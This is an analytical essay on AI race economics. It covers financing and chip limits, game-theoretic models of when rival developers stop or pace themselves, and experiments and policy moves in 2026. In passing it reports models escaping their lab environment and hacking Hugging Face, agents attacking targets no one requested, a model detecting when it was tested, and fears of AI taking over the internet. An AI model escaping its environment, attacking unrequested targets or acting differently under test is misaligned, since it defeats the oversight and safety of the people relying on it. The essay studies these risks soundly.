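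With reinforcement learning, a model produces its own practice material, so developers who run short of text need more computing power and more good problems instead. Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, judges that developers can probably overcome obstacles from data, electricity, investment and changes in methods. For data, that is easier to believe in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, than in work that takes months to judge.

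### The fall in AI shares

The autumn of 2026 tested investors' willingness to keep funding AI. American interest rates had risen late in the summer, and the Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, and seven of the largest technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed the fall to fears about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending.

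Smaller companies that build and rent out data centers suffered most. By November 25, bonds of CoreWeave, the largest of them, yielded almost 18 percent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* reported that DayOne, which runs data centers in Southeast Asia, had put off a share sale of up to $5 billion.

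The leading developers could still raise money, though some more easily than others. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November. Seven technology companies, several of which sell it chips or cloud services, bought another $26 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The shares fell below their offer price within days. Anthropic expected to receive $104.8 billion after costs. That is about a fifth of the $518 billion computing bill that *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) found in its filing. But its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

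OpenAI had a harder time. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised $11 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reported on December 4 that the company's revenue had stalled at $50 billion a year, about 20 percent below its internal goal. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

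Even so, few companies reduced their plans. In late October, Amazon and Google kept their spending forecasts for the year, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Nebius still planned to spend $40–45 billion in 2027. After the elections, OpenAI discussed lowering its expected 2027 capacity because of the threat of restrictions on building, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The four big companies' forecasts came out before the worst of the fall, so how much the fall changed their plans will not be clear until they report again.

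The Information has described capital as the main bottleneck, after a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and another company that rents out computing. That is a fair description of those companies' position. Their problems can also hold back leaders such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on such companies to build for them. For example, Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale cannot finance its West Virginia data center or delivers it late.

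### Why a ceiling seldom ends a race

Chips keep working after their owner stops buying more. When purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent of all the computing power in use. The table shows how the total would change if purchases stopped growing, assuming no chips wear out. Google expects its servers to last six years.

| Years from now | Purchases keep growing 2.5-fold | Purchases stay level | Purchases halve | Purchases stop |
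|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 160 | 130 | 100 |
| 2 | 625 | 220 | 160 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 280 | 190 | 100 |

Even if investors became so nervous that purchases fell by half and stayed there, the total would still almost double in three years. A crash of that size would ruin many companies and slow progress at the frontier, but the survivors could buy the failed companies' data centers cheaply and keep them running.

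Developers also learn to do more with the chips they have. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the number of AI agents that the world's chips could run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much. Three more years of such gains would let today's chips do more than five times as much work. Progress would probably slow somewhat without new chips, since researchers need computing power to test new methods.

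A state may also pay when investors will not. Aschenbrenner estimates in *Situational Awareness* that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of American output in their peak years. The same share today would be about $128 billion a year, nearly three times the cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. A government could therefore keep one or two leading developers going by spending a share of output that the United States has spent before.

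Replacing private investment altogether would be much harder. The four big companies' planned spending for 2026 equals about 2.3 percent of American output, more than five times the peak share of either program, although they spend part of it abroad. A government that took over this spending would need a sum closer to its defense budget, which is about 3 percent of output. Memory factories and power lines would still take time to build with public money, though a frightened government could give its own developers priority access to scarce chips and waive their permits.

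### A ceiling for one side

American controls on chip exports aim to impose a limit on China alone. If the two countries started with equal computing power, and China's purchases stayed level while America's grew 2.5-fold a year, America would have 5.6 times as much computing power as China after three years, as the table shows. If each doubling is worth a little over three months, as the Institute for Progress estimate implied, the controls would add about eight months to the American lead, though Chinese companies would recover part of that by copying.

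The existing limits on chips have gaps. American rules have blocked direct sales of the most advanced chips to China but not their remote use, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) notes, so Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. In November, Washington began requiring data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to obtain licenses before buying American hardware. The operator DayOne, whose largest customer is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has sites in all four countries.

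China's leading developers also have less money to spend. Epoch AI found that the six largest earned about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Arbel and Tokson argue that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to use their computing power more efficiently, which helps them with customers who care about cost.

A limit that affects only one side can weaken a race between companies, since a leader with a secure lead has less reason to hurry. In a race between governments, it gives the restricted side a reason to build its own supply, as Beijing is already doing, and the limit lasts only until that supply is ready.

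Electricity may limit the United States more than China. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the entire American grid has about 1,300 and grows far more slowly. Arbel and Tokson's claim that China added more than the entire American grid has is too high by a factor of about three. American companies also face local opposition that could delay sites they have already planned. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put 30 percent of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times. By the same calculation as for chips, losing 30 percent of one year's additions would shorten the American lead by less than two months. A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for after the elections, would shorten the lead more for every year it lasted.

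## The level of danger at which self-interested rivals stop

A shortage of money or chips slows developers whether or not they want to slow down, but danger could lead them to stop by choice. If the next system is likely enough to ruin its makers along with everyone else, even a developer that cares only about itself has a reason not to build it. Economists have tried to work out how much danger it would take to stop such developers, and they disagree about whether any amount is enough.

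### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each team has a capability, which depends on its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the technology first, and a higher safety level for that team makes disaster less likely. If a disaster happens, every team's payoff is zero.

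Suppose that the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, that team A is 0.3 ahead of team B in capability, and that the loser gets nothing even if there is no disaster. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can win by choosing 0.1, because the 0.4 difference in safety outweighs A's lead. B would do so, since a 10 percent chance of the prize is better than nothing. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where B cannot overtake it even by giving up safety altogether. A wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If A's lead were only 0.1, the chance would be 90 percent. If A's lead were 0.3 but the loser still got half of the prize, B would not try to overtake A at a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

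In this model, danger never makes a team stop. Some team always builds the technology, and a disaster is no worse for a team than losing everything to a rival. The teams choose only once, so none can react to another's restraint. The model explains why teams neglect safety, but it cannot show when they would give up the race.

### Two firms and a growing hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms advances at the same steady speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, both face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would end their profits, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology.

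Each firm compares the percentage by which another step would raise all its future profits with the chance of a disaster in which it would lose them all. It continues while the percentage gain is larger.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.10 per step, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.06, and the hazard is 0.02 times the level reached. At level 3, a tenth of a step adds 1 percent to profit and carries a 0.6 percent chance of disaster, so it is worth taking. At level 6, it carries a 1.2 percent chance and is not worth taking. The firm stops at level 5, where the hazard reaches 0.10 and equals the rate at which its own progress raises profit.

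Two firms that could bind each other to move together would stop much sooner. Each would count the harm that its rival's matching step does to it, so a joint step would be worth only 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, and the hazard reaches 0.04 at level 2. Adding up the hazard along the way gives the chance that a disaster has happened by each level:

| Level at which both stop | Hazard | Chance of disaster on the way | Profit if there is no disaster (start = 100) | Expected profit |
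|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 4% | 108 | 104 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 15% | 117 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 22% | 122 | 95 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 30% | 127 | 89 |

The rivals stop at level 5, where their expected profit is lower than if neither had ever begun.

If A stops at level 2, B still gains 0.10 from another step, so B carries on alone to level 5. A then faces the same danger as if it had kept going, but its profit ends at 90 instead of 122. At level 5, however, B will stop if A does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier never goes past this point in any equilibrium. The same reasoning covers more than two firms, since each knows that the others would see it stop and would stop too.

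The break point can come very late. In one example, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows with its own technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises quickly. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop at about level 1, after a 22 percent chance of disaster. If a one-step lead brings 73 percent of the market, both can go on to about level 3.5, by which point the chance of disaster is 78 percent.

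Firms with comfortable profits stop sooner, because another step increases those profits by a smaller proportion. A developer that still spends far more than it makes, as OpenAI did in 2026, has little profit to protect and much to gain from continuing.

### Seeing the rival stop, and trusting it to

In practice, a firm may not learn for months that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then eventually certain. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second, so both continue past the break point while waiting for the other to stop. The shorter the delay, the lower the limit on how far they overshoot.

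When each firm is sure that the other is sensible, the race can stop even if each would be slow to learn that the other had stopped. Suppose, in the same example, that a step is a year, the hazard stays at 0.12, just past the break point, and both firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than eight years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped.

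Distrust does more damage. Suppose that each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. The paper calls this type "crazy", but a firm that thought the danger imaginary would behave in the same way. In the paper's main example the hazard is 1 a year, so an unchecked race would bring disaster within a year on average. If news of a stop takes two years, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

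| Chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Racing until disaster becomes unlikely if both are willing to stop; at 50% trust, its chance is at most about 4% |

In the middle range neither firm will stop first, but both will stop on an agreed date if each expects the other to.

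These thresholds are low because the danger is so extreme that even a small chance of ending the race is worth a gamble. With the milder hazard of 0.12 and the same two-year delay, under the formulas each firm must put the chance that its rival would stop at 48 percent or more. Below that, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Two firms that had just passed the break point would therefore need much more trust than two firms facing imminent ruin, and by the time a little trust was enough, they might not have long before disaster.

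Faster news does not always help, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof. In the extreme example, suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 percent. If news takes more than 2.3 years, the two can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each would rather wait and see, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 years, stopping first is worth the risk.

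The argument assumes that the danger ends when development ends, but Fudenberg and Koh also sketch what happens if it persists. Suppose another step would permanently raise the yearly chance of disaster by two percentage points and raise profits by 10 percent. For a firm that already lives with a 2 percent chance, the added danger would reduce the value of its future by about 14 percent, which outweighs the extra profit, so it stops. For a firm that lives with a 30 percent chance, the reduction would be only about 5 percent, so it goes on. Firms already in great danger have little future value left to lose, so only a danger that is still growing fast can stop them. *Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping is permanent. If firms could start again, Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could keep a race going past the break point or hold both firms to an earlier stop.

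### Whether shared ruin cancels out

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore the danger until the break point, because a firm that stopped alone would be no safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) applies that reasoning to the whole race and concludes that no danger is great enough to stop it.

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys first pays an investment cost and, if the system is safe, takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same damage. Suppose the investment is $1 trillion, the prize is $2 trillion, the chance that the system is safe is 80 percent, and the damage to each state is $50 trillion. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 50 − 1, a loss of $9.4 trillion. The follower's expected loss is 0.2 × 50, or $10 trillion, so deploying first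 is better than letting the rival do so by $0.6 trillion. If the damage were $100 trillion, the expected losses would be $19.4 trillion and $20 trillion, and deploying first would still be better by $0.6 trillion, because the expected damage is the same whichever state deploys.

With these numbers, a state deploys once the prize exceeds $1.25 trillion. A state with no rival would wait until the prize exceeded $13.75 trillion, and a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until it exceeded $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between $1.25 trillion and $13.75 trillion the "suicide region". It widens as the damage grows, because greater damage raises the upper figure but not the lower one. Tan argues that nuclear weapons are different because a state that holds back from a first strike survives if the other side also holds back, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

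But both states could also hold back from deploying AI. In the example, each would then get about zero, far better than losing $9.4 trillion. Tan leaves this outcome out of the comparison by calculating the follower's payoff as if the rival deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, found that restraint can be stable once the harm from an AI escaping control exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas rivals in a race already under way accelerate by default.

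Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. Past the break point in *Racing to Ruin*, a rival that sees the other side stop prefers to stop too, whereas in Tan's model it goes ahead regardless. Tan's model fits a race in which one side is days from deploying and either cannot tell what the other is doing or knows that the other does not care. It fits less well when two developers are years from deployment and can watch each other. Tan concedes that a leader with reliable proof that its rival was far behind could weigh the danger as if it were alone, but still expects a sprint at the end, because the lagging side might rush out an unsafe system on learning that the leader was close.

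Greater danger speeds up the race when a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 percent, the difference adds a tenth of the damage to the value of going first. That is $5 trillion if the damage is $50 trillion and $10 trillion if it is $100 trillion. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each presented their own company as a safer alternative to its rivals.

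For this reason Tan doubts that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that it would, because a higher hazard brings the break point closer. An accident would probably make a developer more likely to stop if it expected its rival to be frightened too, but more likely to hurry if it thought its rival was reckless.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A state or company could post collateral and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Matching the planner's choice would require collateral worth twice the damage to one side, or $100 trillion in the example, which Tan admits nobody could pay. The winner could also promise the runner-up a share of the prize, as in the less hostile version of the Armstrong model. The share would have to be 48 percent, and a state would have to trust its rival to hand it over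 after winning.

### States weighing defeat against ruin

A firm in these models can lose only its profits, but a government may think that domination by a rival is as bad as destruction, which makes it harder to frighten into stopping. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test setting the atmosphere on fire. Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to think like Compton, and their argument does not depend on their doing so.

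Each state's fear of a race is enough to make it hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepts a 10 percent chance of losing control to avoid a 20 percent chance that China reaches advanced AI. The 20 percent is the chance that China keeps racing if the United States holds back. Tan makes the same assumption, but here it is a probability that diplomacy can change. Katzke and Futerman say that because joint restraint is worth so much more than a joint race, inspections can be far from perfect. Inspections would mainly create some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep its word.

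Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control would have to be. They set the value of safely winning superintelligence at 1 and the value of losing to a rival at 0 in the harshest case. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base that figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. The cost of a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning. With their formulas and a low level of technological uncertainty, the outcomes are:

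| Cost of catastrophe (safe win = 1) | Evenly matched states | One state with an 88% chance of winning an equal contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Each stops if the other does | The leader stops and the laggard races |
| 5 | Each stops if the other does | Both stop |
| 10 | Both stop | Both stop |

For evenly matched states, the first change comes at 1.6 and the second at 8.9. Between those values, the states need to trust each other. A clear lead can remove that need, because the leader is likely to win anyway and gains little from cutting corners. But if the cost is moderate, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution. Washington wants the largest possible lead, which could make it safer for the United States to stop but give China more reason to race.

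The thresholds fall when winning matters less or depends more on luck. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, evenly matched states stop together at a cost of 0.8 and stop alone at 5.9. If the technological uncertainty doubles, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

Although the paper is about a moratorium, its model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins, only without any risk of catastrophe. The calculation therefore compares a reckless race with a perfectly safe one. A moratorium that left both states without superintelligence would have different payoffs, and it might appeal more to a state that feared losing and less to one that expected to win.

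Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now see more harm in losing control of AI, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. Their evidence includes the Biden administration's October 2023 order, which required developers to share safety test results, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The perceived harm can therefore fall as well as rise, and an election can change it while the real danger stays the same.

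Some writers doubt that racing serves even a state's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as a policy aimed mainly at reaching artificial general intelligence before anyone else, which means rejecting rules that slow one's own developers and trying to slow everyone else's. It argues that this policy faces severe problems even if one accepts much of its supporters' worldview.

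Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing chess determinedly, but if all the prizes are for checkers, it is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this does not prove that a horse is worth having.

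This argument weakens the common inference that the pace of the American and Chinese companies proves each would race whatever the other did. Two developers that would both prefer to stop but do not trust each other would look the same from outside. The argument does not show that speed is a mistake, because below the break point in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that stops alone loses by it.

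### Races in the laboratory

All these models assume that racers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people behave. About 340 people, recruited online, played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

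Only players who won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. When the maximum was 90 percent, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each for two who were always safe.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at the 90 percent maximum than at the 60 percent maximum, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. By contrast, in a simulation of the same game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, the share of unsafe choices fell from 98 percent at the 60 percent maximum to 2 percent at the 90 percent maximum. To match the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had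 to assume that people responded only weakly to payoffs and often changed strategy at random.

Players responded to their rivals instead. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just played unsafely. When both had just played safely, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, so players who fell behind took more risks. Players who began with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them.

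The experiment cannot test whether rivals stop together when danger is high, because nobody could leave the race and one player's setback did not harm the other. The risk was more like a company's own bankruptcy than a catastrophe shared by two companies. The experiment does suggest that a developer may watch its rival's last move more closely than the size of the danger.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

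| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

The people varied far more from one another than most of the models did. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's races followed one cautious pattern, while people used every pattern the researchers identified.

Models may understand such a game poorly. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. It also played differently after changes that left the game itself the same. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each move, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent. When they replaced the words "safe" and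 "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected its choices only when P meant safe. They did not run the same detailed test on the seven models in the comparison, so a low share of unsafe choices among those models may reflect caution, a misunderstanding or the wording.

Races with three to five players showed no simple relationship between the number of competitors and risk-taking. Like the human players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, making unsafe choices 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When the instructions described the head of its company as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in the lead.

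## Slowing down by company choice or common rule

Companies that would refuse to stop for good might still accept a pace slow enough for safety research to keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two rival firms could hold each other to such a pace without government enforcement. In their model, the hazard lasts only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and either firm can slow down or speed up again at any time.

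### Two cutoffs

In one of their examples, safety advances at half the top speed of development. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1. Each firm's profit therefore rises at a rate of 1 if both race, and at 0.5 if both pace themselves at half speed. The extra 0.5 from racing is worth the danger only while the hazard is below 0.5. Below that cutoff, either firm would do better by racing, whatever its rival did, than by pacing together forever, so no promise to pace can last.

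A second cutoff applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader drops to half speed, it loses half the growth from its own progress, a loss at rate 1, but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile once the hazard exceeds 1. Above this cutoff, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would slow down even if it expected its rival to keep racing.

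Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms are in a coordination game. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

The model does not fix the length of a unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own progress raises its profit by about 20 percent a year, the firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. The table applies the paper's formulas on that scale, assuming the hazard stays the same however far ahead of safety the firms are.

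| Hazard per year | Value of racing together (pacing together = 100) | Equilibria | Longest time a firm's work can stay hidden if pacing is to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 111 | Racing | Pacing never holds |
| 5.5% | 98 | Racing and pacing | 5 months |
| 7.5% | 91 | Racing and pacing | 2.7 years |
| 9.5% | 85 | Racing and pacing | 8.7 years |
| 12.5% | 77 | Pacing | No limit |

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at nine tenths of top speed, the cutoffs would be 1 and 2 percent a year, because firms would gain so little by racing that a small danger would deter them. But if the hazard grows with the gap between capabilities and safety, the racing equilibrium survives even when safety almost keeps up, because the gap stays small.

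An agreement to pace can also come too late. Firms already ahead of safety must pause until it catches up, losing profit growth and remaining in danger while they wait. With a hazard of 7.5 percent a year, two equally advanced firms will wait at most about ten months. If safety needs longer, both prefer to race, even though they would have chosen to pace if they had started earlier.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by slowing down or pausing while the firm behind races to catch up. The two then advance together.

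### The threat of a renewed race

In the middle range, fear of restarting the race keeps both firms at the slower pace. Each firm paces as long as the other has always done so, and both race forever if either speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms can keep each other pacing in this way exactly when both prefer pacing together to racing together. The threat is believable because, below the upper cutoff, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. If each firm sees immediately what the other is doing, a firm that speeds up never gets ahead. With a 7.5 percent hazard, it exchanges a future worth 100 for one worth 91.

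Hidden work weakens the threat, because companies build and use models internally for months before releasing them. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a year, a cheat can run at full speed for that year while its rival stays at half speed, and end up half a year ahead. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot catch up, so the cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes. Cheating becomes more profitable the longer the work stays hidden, which is why the last column of the table gives a limit.

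Just above the lower cutoff, at 5.5 percent a year, pacing breaks down if work stays hidden for more than five months. That is close to the delays that already occur. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside each firm, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on the firm's unreleased models.

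The firms in the model agree on how large the hazard is, but real firms do not. A company that estimated the hazard at 2 percent a year would race whatever its rival believed. A government or a third company could also upset the arrangement by racing. In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. Firms that also cared about other people's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

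### What a common rule could buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a slower race between three firms would improve safety. The calculation covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers.

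The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and Gan assumes that racing firms then put half their computing power into capability research. None of these figures is a measurement. Given them, the model yields the following:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
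|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three firms, one rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three firms, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three firms, one rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row still allows considerable research, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of the total would be more than three times what racing firms devote to research at the start.

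In the model, firms under a common rule accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the loss from receiving their profits a month later. A racing firm requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It requires 0.5 points more because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and another 7.5 because it might lose the commercial prize to a rival.

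Fear of losing the prize is therefore the main driver of the race in these results, partly because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing firms would choose to spend half their computing power on research, a share too high for discounting and shared danger to explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the prize explains less than half of the gap on average. If takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

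One firm's restraint does much less than a common rule. If one of the three firms cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop just over a quarter as large as the one the common rule would bring. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

Devoting more computing power to safety also reduces risk less than it seems to. In Gan's model, when every firm's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing firms put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

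In Gan's model, open publication would have the same effect as the rule. If every firm published its research findings immediately, no firm could get ahead and each would bear the full danger added by its own research, so all would slow to the common pace voluntarily. Gan concedes that real publication falls short of this, because firms release findings late and withhold some, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The leading companies have also become less open, hiding their models' reasoning from anyone who might copy it.

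Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether voluntary pledges can hold because their models make different assumptions about what firms can do. In Gan's model, each firm chooses one speed for the whole takeoff, so no firm can punish a rival for cheating and pledges never hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to each other, so a pledge can hold in the middle range. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether companies can detect a rival's acceleration within months.

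In both models, the case for slowing down also depends on safety research producing useful results in the extra time. When Gan assumes that researchers learn nothing useful about safety during takeoff, slower development only prolongs the dangerous period, so neither would racing firms choose it nor would a common rule require it.

### The open letter and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped their lab environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fudenberg and Koh reported more than 1,300 signatories by September.

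They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the request was only to prepare the means of slowing down, not to use them yet. People who disagreed about the size of the danger could therefore sign the letter.

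OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival laboratory, signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters in a coordination game because a firm will slow down only if it believes that its rivals want to as well and that they believe the same of it.

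OpenAI then slowed down on its own. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its research environments. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold.

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls the pause expensive and admirable but not enough. Safety testers found that OpenAI's new model, Astra, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI they could not judge whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

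Rodriguez also points to a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety rules that lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This resembles the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since each firm's care depends on the other's. Such a threat deters a rival only if the rival wants to avoid the race. Otherwise, it lets both companies cut corners on safety.

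### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Altman had rejected a widely signed call for a pause in 2023. In the second week of September 2026 he told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories, though some companies might not agree, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

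Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. Progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. In the Hugging Face incident, many AI agents had worked together to attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

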